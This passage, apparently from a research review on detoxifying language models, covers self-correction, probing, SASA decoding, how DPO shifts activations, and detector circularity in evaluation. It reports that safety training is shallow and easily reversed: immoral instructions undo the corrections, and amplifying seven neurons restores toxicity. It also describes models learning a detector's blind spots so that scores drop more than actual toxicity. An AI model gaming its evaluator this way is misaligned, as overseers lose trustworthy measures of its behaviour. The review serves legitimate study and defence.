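The same lead author has tested the hypothesis in several ways. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared intrinsic correction with correction using written feedback from DeepSeek's chat model. Mistral-7B's average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts started at 0.053. After five rounds it fell to 0.043 with instructions alone and to 0.022 with the outside feedback, roughly three times the reduction. This agrees with CRITIC, and here the model giving feedback did not also grade the outputs. When Mistral-7B also reasoned step by step, toxicity with outside feedback was slightly higher, at 0.029. The researchers found that the model relied more on its own reasoning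 than on the feedback.

They then showed the model two of its answers from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a newer model trained for reasoning, did no better. Its answers became less toxic with each round, but its choices became less accurate, and by the fifth round they were worse than with no revision history.

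The revising models seem to avoid toxicity without recognising it, the opposite of SRD's result. The results probably differ because SRD's models had to tell hateful statements from harmless ones, while the revising models had to rank two answers to the same prompt. With an average toxicity of about 0.05, both answers were usually harmless. A model could reliably recognise an insult and still fail to predict which of two harmless sentences Perspective would score lower.

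Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked why the corrections work if they are superficial. They repeated the instruction for ten rounds with Zephyr-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and toxicity levelled off within about six. They argue that the instruction activates a concept of non-toxic language, which makes the model more certain of what to write, so its answers vary less from round to round.

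The researchers also inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The activations immediately shifted towards toxicity, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The paper describes the activated concepts as irreversible, but this experiment seems to show that a single instruction can easily reverse them. The model's behaviour depended on its latest instruction, so the rounds of correction had left no lasting preference for harmless text.

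Research on stereotypes gives more direct evidence that models can correct a biased answer without reliably recognising the bias. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) took BBQ questions that models had answered without bias after an instruction, and asked the models whether a biased version of the same story contained a stereotype about a particular group. The models answered this two-choice question correctly in only 63% to 67% of cases.

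The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on stories followed by a statement of the stereotype they contained, to see whether this would improve both abilities.

| Stereotypes about | Correction, before → after | Diagnosis, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.891 → 0.815 | 0.623 → 0.668 |
| Age | 0.841 → 0.649 | 0.611 → 0.687 |
| Nationality | 0.907 → 0.930 | 0.633 → 0.603 |

In each category, either diagnosis or correction improved while the other got worse. If the model had based its corrections on its diagnoses, the two would probably have improved together. Toxicity may differ, because an insult is often recognisable from its wording, while a stereotype has to be inferred.

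Developers could instead train a model to base each correction on a diagnosis. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with small Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*. For openly toxic replies, the training text identifies the offending words, then explains how removing them improves the reply. For veiled ones, such as a suggestion to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home, it describes the actions the reply implies, their consequences and the moral principles they violate, then gives a revision. An existing language model wrote these explanations.

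Chen and colleagues report that this training corrected replies better than plain fine-tuning or ordinary step-by-step reasoning, including on kinds of text absent from the training data. Like CMD, the training has the model write out the diagnosis before the revision.

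## What detoxification training changes inside the model

Language models that can recognise toxic text often still produce it, and training them to avoid it does not always make them better at recognising it. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the models' hidden activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token of a text (1,024 numbers per token in GPT-2 Medium). Each layer processes a token's list and adds the result to it, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. Comparing the activations before and after training can show whether training changed how the model distinguishes toxic text or only which words it writes.

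### What a probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

P(toxic | x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations and σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled texts. The weights define a direction, and the probe gives a text a higher toxicity score the further its activations lie along that direction.

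An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that later layers may be unable to use what a probe can decode. A failed probe doesn't reliably show that the information is absent either, because the model may store it in a form that the probe can't read. A larger probe could read more forms, but *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that it may learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy would reveal little about the model.

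Probe accuracy also appears to be an imperfect guide to which attention heads to steer. *CausalDetox* (2026) selects heads by estimating how necessary and sufficient each one is for toxic output, whereas Li and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes. In a human evaluation, steering the causally selected heads reduced toxicity by 23.3%, compared with 15.4% for the heads selected by probe accuracy.

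### What models carry without detoxification training

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether pretrained models could recognise toxicity without training for the task. They gave a model a sentence in quotation marks, asked a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They call this self-diagnosis. GPT-2 generated the sentences, and Perspective labelled them for toxicity and five related attributes.

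The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT2-XL averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, averaged 87.3%. The test was easier than ordinary moderation because, for each attribute, it used the 10,000 sentences that Perspective rated highest and the 10,000 it rated lowest. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced almost every model's accuracy.

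The same model, GPT2-XL, found only 3.8% of toxic segments when Tang and colleagues prompted it to write them out. Finding segments is harder than judging sentences, but the two studies also scored the model differently. Schick and colleagues set the threshold on 2,000 labelled examples, so a model that always gave "No" a higher probability than "Yes" could still score well if the gap was smaller for toxic sentences. GPT2-XL probably carries more information about toxicity than its written answers show.

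SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling) takes the distinction directly from the activations. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, run labelled comments through a model and average its activations at the last token, which gives μ₁ for non-toxic comments and μ₂ for toxic ones. The matrix Σ records how the activations vary within the two classes. A boundary between a toxic and a non-toxic region then follows from a formula:

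w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

A text with activations g lies at a distance from this boundary of

m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

which is positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side. As the model writes, SASA calculates m for the text extended by each likely next token. It converts these distances into positive numbers π that add up to 1, and draws the next token from

p = softmax(logit + β · π)

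The logit is the model's own score for a token, β sets how strongly π changes that score, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Suppose β = 100, "die" has a logit of 3 and π = 0.01, and "find" has a logit of 2 and π = 0.03. Adding βπ raises the scores to 4 and 5, so "die" goes from 2.7 times as probable as "find" to a little over a third as probable.

The table compares SASA with RAD (Reward-Augmented Decoding), which adjusts the scores in the same way but uses a separate reward model. All the prompts are from RealToxicityPrompts, and the "challenging" ones reliably provoke toxic text. Both methods use β = 500.

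| Model and prompts | Toxicity probability, unchanged | With RAD | With SASA | Perplexity, unchanged → SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 6.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, non-toxic | 0.190 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 5.1 → 7.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, challenging | 0.974 | 0.499 | 0.447 | 5.3 → 7.2 |

SASA did slightly better than RAD without a second model, so LLaMA2-7B's own activations were at least as useful as an external detector. But Ko and colleagues still needed about two million rated comments from Jigsaw's data to find the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in those activations, and they counted any comment with a label above zero as toxic. SASA is in effect a toxicity detector that takes the language model's activations as input, and it has to run at every token.

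The boundary also let through many words that a simple word list would catch. Adding a ban on 403 words reduced expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts from 0.426 to 0.178, though perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

SASA reduced toxicity probability by 81% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 54% in LLaMA2-7B, which has had no safety training. Ko and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model's activations are more informative about toxicity. However, the two models are from different generations, so the gap may have other causes. Isolating the effect of safety training requires comparing the same model before and after it.

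### How DPO changed GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made this comparison for GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. They concentrated on the neurons in each layer's MLP, a small network that processes the activations of one token at a time. Its output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The key vector kᵢ determines when neuron i is active, and the value vector vᵢ determines what it adds to the activations. The function f lets large positive inputs through and maps most negative ones to slightly below zero. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, with 4,096 of these neurons in each layer.

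The researchers located toxic directions in four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations for comments from Jigsaw's data. It classified 94% of the validation comments correctly.
2. They selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe's weights.
3. They checked which words these vectors make more probable. One promotes swear words, another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".
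4. They subtracted a direction from the final activations while GPT-2 continued 1,199 challenging prompts. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with the probe's direction and to 0.305 with a single value vector.

The last step shows that the directions affect what GPT-2 writes. The final activations determine the next word almost directly, so subtracting a direction that promotes swear words is close to banning those words.

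Each preference pair contained two continuations of a sentence from Wikipedia. GPT-2's ordinary continuation was the preferred one, and PPLM produced the other by using the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity. There were 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,000. Average toxicity fell to 0.208. After the prompt "Holy", the most probable next word changed from a swear word to "cow", although the swear word was still among the top five.

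DPO barely changed the weights. The cosine similarity between old and new parameters, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was above 0.99 throughout. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons were less active because the activations reaching them had shifted away from their keys. This shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, was similar across prompts and came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers.

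Most of those neurons were nearly inactive, with activations slightly below zero. Suppose 50,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training changes each value vector by −0.001 along some direction. Each neuron adds only 0.0001 to the shift, but together they add 5. Training can therefore shift the activations substantially while changing each neuron only slightly.

The researchers could also reverse the effect of the training. They multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which makes the neurons respond more strongly, and toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. Perplexity hardly changed. DPO had left the model's capacity for toxic text in place and shifted its activations to bypass it.

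This experiment does not rule out another explanation of the improvement. Amplifying toxic neurons tenfold can make a model toxic even if suppressing them had contributed little to DPO's effect. The training pairs also make the result more likely, because PPLM generated every toxic example by pushing activations along the probe's direction, and training against those examples would move the activations the other way.

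### Many small changes instead of a few toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much the toxic neurons contribute to DPO's effect. They trained four models with DPO on pairs made by Lee and colleagues' method. Then they took each original model and changed only selected neurons, setting them to their average activations after DPO. If DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the toxic neurons' activations, changing only those neurons should reproduce the reduction.

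Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe reproduced only 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Of these four models, Lee and colleagues' explanation best fits GPT-2 Medium, the one they studied.

DPO slightly changed the activations of neurons throughout the MLPs. A little over half of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after training, and the others contributed more. A neuron can contribute less either because its value vector points towards toxicity and it becomes less active, or because its value vector points away from toxicity and it becomes more active. Yang and colleagues split these two kinds by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training, which gives four groups. They also edited the models without training, by shifting 55% of the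 neurons by 1% in whichever direction reduces toxicity. The table gives average toxicity on the challenging prompts, as scored by Detoxify.

| Model | Unchanged | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | 1% edit, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
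| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

Patching all four groups was likely to work, because Yang and colleagues put a neuron in a group only if DPO had reduced its contribution to toxicity. The 1% edit is stronger evidence because it uses nothing from the trained model, but it does reduce language quality somewhat. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196 after the edit, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

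Both studies found that DPO hardly changes the weights, spreads its effect over many neurons and leaves the model able to produce toxic text, but they disagree about how the small changes reduce toxicity. Lee and colleagues argue that the changes keep a few toxic neurons from becoming active. Yang and colleagues argue that most of the reduction comes directly from the sum of the changes. The second explanation fits the larger models much better.

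*MetaSteer* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect an offset. It describes DPO as approximately adding one fixed direction to the activations:

h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + α · d

When the pairs are whole continuations, the derivation is exact only at the first token where the better and worse texts differ. Even at that token, the direction can vary between pairs. Pairs are more likely to share a direction when they all contrast the same thing, as toxicity pairs do.

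### Evidence from newer models

Later research also finds that toxicity does not depend on just a few neurons. In *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), removing the 500 most toxic vectors reduced toxicity scores by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3, because the remaining vectors can still combine to produce toxic content. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) finds that the toxic directions in four models generally occupy less than 1% of the available dimensions. The two results are compatible, since thousands of neurons can each add a little to the same few directions.

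The layers that respond most differently to toxic and neutral text vary between models. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) found them among the first seven layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A method tuned to the layers of one model may therefore miss the relevant ones in another.

Detoxification training can also make toxic and harmless replies harder to tell apart in the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO and then fitted new probes to its activations to separate the two kinds of reply. With preference pairs chosen using an ordinary toxicity classifier, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%, and the new probes had an AUC of 0.770. With pairs chosen using a probe on the model's own activations, 14%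 of replies were toxic, but the new probes had an AUC of 0.926.

Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the results as noisy. The few toxic replies that remain after training may also be the least obvious ones, which would lower any probe's score. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies to 38%, yet new probes still scored 0.958. Evidently, a model's behaviour can become much worse while probes can still clearly distinguish toxic from non-toxic text.

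DPO's effect varies by model, and other preference methods can have the opposite effect. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on three models, using general preference data. DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder for a linear probe to separate in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but two other methods, KTO and GRPO, made them easier to separate. These answers differed in overall quality, so the results may not carry over to toxicity.

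Penalising toxic text from the start of training seems to leave less toxicity in the model for later training to bypass. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then penalise the model for predicting the worst 2% of tokens and train it on the rest as usual. They report that the resulting models have no toxic directions in their layers, whereas aligned models often develop a distinct pattern of rejecting toxic content. A model without toxic directions may be harder to turn toxic again, but it might also be worse at recognising abuse, as Longpre and colleagues found for models trained on strictly filtered text.

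### A detector or a habit

In their patching experiment, Yang and colleagues held each patched neuron at its own fixed value across all prompts and still reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in all four models. This suggests that a constant push away from toxic words is enough to produce most of the effect, which fits a changed output habit better than a new toxicity detector. If DPO had taught the models to detect toxicity and respond to it, the training should change activations more in hostile contexts than in friendly ones. Yang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both measured the changes on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so their studies can't rule out that DPO also taught the models to respond differently to harmless contexts.

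The habit also seems to depend largely on vocabulary. Yang and colleagues repeated their 1% edit without a probe, using only the difference between the embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words such as "thanks" and "welcome". This achieved 70% to 98% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Insults made of harmless words might be much less affected.

The findings therefore fit both descriptions, but at different stages of training. Pretraining gives a model much of what a detector needs, and self-diagnosis and SASA can use it without changing the weights. DPO mostly makes the model more likely to choose other words, without making that choice depend on its internal distinction between toxic and non-toxic text. Yang and colleagues warn that because this change is spread thinly across the model, small disturbances anywhere in it may undo the change. That would help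 explain why fine-tuning on reasoning made models more toxic in Kini and colleagues' experiment.

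## Whether a lower toxicity score means less toxicity

If detoxification training mostly changes which words a model chooses, it may also teach the model which words a particular detector flags. The model's toxicity score would then fall further than its toxicity. This is hard to rule out because the same detector is often used to guide the training and score the result.

### One detector in several roles

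If the same detector labels the training data, selects the examples and grades the finished model, a model that has learned the detector's mistakes still scores well, because the test makes the same mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues find this circularity in much of the research that relies on Perspective, though they acknowledge that their argument is based on qualitative evidence.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, 100 of them toxic. The detector flags 80 of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones, 110 in all. Training against this detector removes 90% of the texts it flags. If harmless texts that the detector doesn't flag replace them, the number of flagged texts falls from 110 to 11, but the number of toxic texts falls by only 72%, from 100 to 28. If half of the removed toxic texts instead come back as insults that the detector misses, the model writes 64 toxic texts,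 and the detector still flags only 11. Choosing the lowest-scoring of several candidates, as CMD does, adds to this risk, because a candidate can score lowest either because it is clean or because the detector misses its insult.

CMD, HSPD and SRD use detectors in different roles.

| Method | Finds the toxic text | Selects the training examples | Grades the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD | Segment-CNN, trained on Perspective's scores | Perspective | Perspective |
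| HSPD | No detector, since the source texts are hate speech written by people | Detoxify | Detoxify |
| SRD | The model itself | The model itself | Perspective |

CMD's evaluation is the most circular. Tang and colleagues also used Perspective to determine the correct answers when they tested whether models could find toxic segments. Their human raters judged only whether the text was coherent and fit its context, so Perspective was the only measure of toxicity. HSPD did well on hate about disability, a category missing from its training data, but *Detoxification for LLM* used Detoxify to score that test too.

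SRD does not use the grader in training, but the grader can still miss toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* tests its models mainly on ToxiGen, where most of the toxicity is implicit, and Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech. A continuation that repeats a stereotype without crude words could therefore be scored as harmless.

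### What people thought of the text

Welbl and colleagues had people check the scores. For each version of their model, they selected 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens, cut at the end of a sentence. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation as "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers discarded the "not sure" ratings, about 1% of the total, counted "very toxic" and "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the results.

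The raters read the prompt but judged only what the continuation added. According to their instructions, "in nice houses" is toxic if it follows "Poor people don't deserve to live". A detector that scores only the continuation would probably miss this.

Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 across all versions of the model (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The instructions were unclear about how to rate satire, quotations of toxic text and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis.

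Average human toxicity ratings fell after detoxification, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. This is strong evidence that detoxification does more than lower the detector's scores, because otherwise people would have noticed no improvement. The sample also included many low-scoring texts, so the raters, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' study of SGEAT, had a good chance to notice toxicity that Perspective had missed.

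Still, 300 texts are too few to rule out a small amount of hidden toxicity. High-scoring text is rare after detoxification, so Welbl and colleagues selected more of it and weighted the ratings to compensate. Only 105 of the 300 came from the lowest quarter of the toxicity scale. If 97% of a model's output falls in that quarter, one toxic text among the 105 raises its estimated toxicity by about 0.9 percentage points.

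People disagreed with Perspective most about the texts it scored highest. When a model had been strongly detoxified, they judged most of its continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This would happen even if the detector's error rates stayed the same, because false alarms make up a larger share of its flags when toxic text is rare.

For a strongly detoxified model, the score tends to exaggerate the remaining toxicity. Lowering the score further may mostly remove false alarms, which would make little difference to readers.

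The standard test also causes some false alarms because it stops each continuation after 20 tokens, which can cut a word like "assistant" down to "ass". Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with longer continuations and removed unfinished sentences. On toxic prompts, the strictly filtered model's toxicity probability fell from 0.41 to 0.24, while the unfiltered model's hardly changed, from 0.87 to 0.86. Cut-off words may explain only part of the drop, because the length of the texts also changed.

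The researchers also measured how closely two detectors' rankings of the texts matched people's rankings. In the table, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Version of the model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training data strictly filtered with Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filtered with BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |

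If a detector becomes less reliable mainly because it selected the text, its agreement with people should fall most after its own filter. Perspective did lose far more agreement than BERT after its own data filter. But BERT's agreement rose slightly after its own output filter, while Perspective's fell. The detector's role in selecting the text can't explain both results, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

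### False alarms that models inherit

A detector's false alarms affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues report in their review that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. They also describe an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, although the equivalent English insult scored 0.97.

Detoxification makes abusive text rarer, so false alarms about identity terms can make up a larger share of the text that still scores as toxic. In Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and in 4.1% of those with a Perspective score above 0.5. In the strictly filtered model, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

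Detectors also give higher scores to text in African-American English (AAE). Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in AAE with tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE), their term for the variety associated with white speakers, and also used the tweets as prompts.

| Measure | AAE | WAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a Perspective score above 0.5 | 27.9% | 15.4% |
| Toxicity probability, unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
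| Toxicity probability, strictly filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, unfiltered model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating, strictly filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The tweets may differ in content as well as dialect, so the first row does not prove that Perspective is biased. But people rated the continuations about equally toxic in both dialects, which suggests that much of the gap in toxicity probability comes from the detector. Still, each average covers only 100 continuations and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so a small real difference could go unnoticed.

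A filter that removes harmless text about a group, or in its dialect, leaves the model less of that text to learn from. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for sentences about women than for those about men, and more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The loss also rose more for tweets in AAE than for tweets in WAE, and the unfiltered model's loss was already higher on the AAE tweets, at 5.53 compared with 4.77.

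*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), by Xu, Pathak and colleagues, found larger effects. (This is a different Xu from the one who wrote *Leashing the Inner Demons*.) The researchers detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways, all of which relied on Civil Comments ratings: further training on clean comments, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, including pairs that expressed the same content in African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English (WAE).

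PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. Under the strongest GeDi setting the researchers plotted, it was almost 400 times as high on AAE as on WAE. That is an extreme case, and they used a much weaker setting in their main comparison because GeDi's default made perplexity nearly infinite. Some of the increase on all the tweets probably also comes from the change from comments to Twitter.

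Crowd workers compared the detoxified text with GPT-2's on 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified text less toxic, but every method stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in AAE. For example, one AAE prompt ended with "I told him I might be a Virgin", and PPLM continued with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'".

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the rated comments. Crowd workers who don't know AAE often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to associate a group's name with toxicity. Like filtering the pretraining data, further training on clean comments puts this bias into the model's weights. With the other three methods, the bias disappears when the developer switches them off.

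A small rise in loss does not show that a method is fair. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

(1/n) · log(1/ε)

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about women and accepts everything else. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most log(100)/100 ≈ 0.05, but the model would almost never produce text about women.

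Newer methods can have the same problem. CMD depends on Perspective, and HSPD depends on Detoxify, whose documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. HSPD rewrites text that really is hateful, so it doesn't delete harmless text by mistake, but its ranking could favour rewrites that leave out a group's name. For example, a rewrite that keeps the word "gay", with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90, would score 0.80. A rewrite without the word, with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.75, would score 0.865 and rank higher. SRD replaces the detector with the model's own judgement, which may have similar biases. The main tests of these three methods measure toxicity, fluency and general knowledge, so they can't show whether a model has become worse at AAE.

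A higher filtering threshold might reduce the bias. Welbl and colleagues point out that Jigsaw optimised its bias corrections for high scores, and that a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 is advisable for moderating comments. They filtered their training data at much lower thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.2.

### Scores that changed after publication

A Perspective score also depends on when someone requested it, because Jigsaw has retrained the model without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023, more than two years after its release (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The text was the same, but the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (They call this a 49% decrease, but their counts give 46%.) More than 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232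 went the other way.

Such changes can make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months later and got 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had copied its comparison figures from the DExperts paper, which used an older version of Perspective. Rescoring everything at once lowered the other methods' scores too, but by different amounts. As a result, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had before, while further training on clean text looked relatively less toxic.

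Rescoring also changed the model rankings on HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old and compared 37 language models at the time. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of the models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Researchers can also understate toxicity by rescoring the continuations but not the prompts. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that score as non-toxic under the new version of the detector, and these lead to less toxic continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring all available text with the same version before comparing methods. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, the older models' outputs need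 rescoring too.

After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to follow this advice. Anyone who repeats the CMD or SRD experiments will get new continuations that Perspective can't score. Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores covers only existing texts and contains identifiers instead of the texts, some of which may no longer be available. HSPD's results will be easier to check because researchers can keep a copy of Detoxify.

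Until the closure, researchers can score saved model outputs with both Perspective and its replacement to see how much the two differ on text written by models. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights.

### A test that separates toxicity from a detector's habits

A fair test would compare two models whose training differs only in whether a detector influenced it. The test needs texts on which people and the detector disagree, because texts on which they agree can't show whether the model learned about toxicity or only about the detector. The table shows how the detector's influence should change the probability the model gives each kind of text.

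| Test text | If the model learned to avoid toxicity | If it learned the detector's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, and the detector flags it | Lower | Lower |
| Toxic, but the detector misses it | Lower | Unchanged |
| Harmless, but the detector flags it | Unchanged | Lower |
| Harmless, and the detector passes it | Unchanged | Unchanged |

For a text x of n tokens, the change per token is

d(x) = (1/n) · [log p_trained(x) − log p_control(x)]

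where p_control comes from the model trained without the detector. Suppose that d averages −0.1 on ordinary harmless text, −0.9 on toxic text that the detector flags, −0.2 on toxic text that it misses, and −0.7 on harmless text that it wrongly flags. The model would then have learned mostly the detector's habits. A real model would probably have learned some of both.

ToxiGen's implicit statements could supply toxic texts that the detector misses, and harmless tweets in AAE or harmless sentences that mention minorities could supply its false alarms. To test unseen categories, a developer could leave one kind of hate out of the training data, as the HSPD researchers did with disability. Repeating this with other kinds would show whether the result depends on how closely the omitted category resembles the rest.

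The researchers should also sample continuations from both models, because small changes in probability can hide bias. The second toxicity detector should have learned from different ratings than the first. Detoxify and Perspective are poor checks on each other because their training ratings overlap. Human raters should see both low-scoring and high-scoring texts without knowing which model wrote them.

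The same texts can test whether the models recognise toxicity. The researchers would ask both models which texts are toxic, then count how often each model agrees with the human raters and how often it agrees with the detector. They should use only the texts on which the raters agree, since the others have no clear right answer.

Rating text for toxicity can harm the raters. In Welbl and colleagues' survey, 30.2% of annotators said at least once that the work harmed their well-being much more than similar tasks without toxic text, and another 32.1% said at most "a bit more". Researchers could need fewer ratings if they ran two detectors trained on different data and had people rate mainly the texts on which the detectors disagree. People would still need to rate a smaller random sample of the other texts, because both detectors can miss the same insult.
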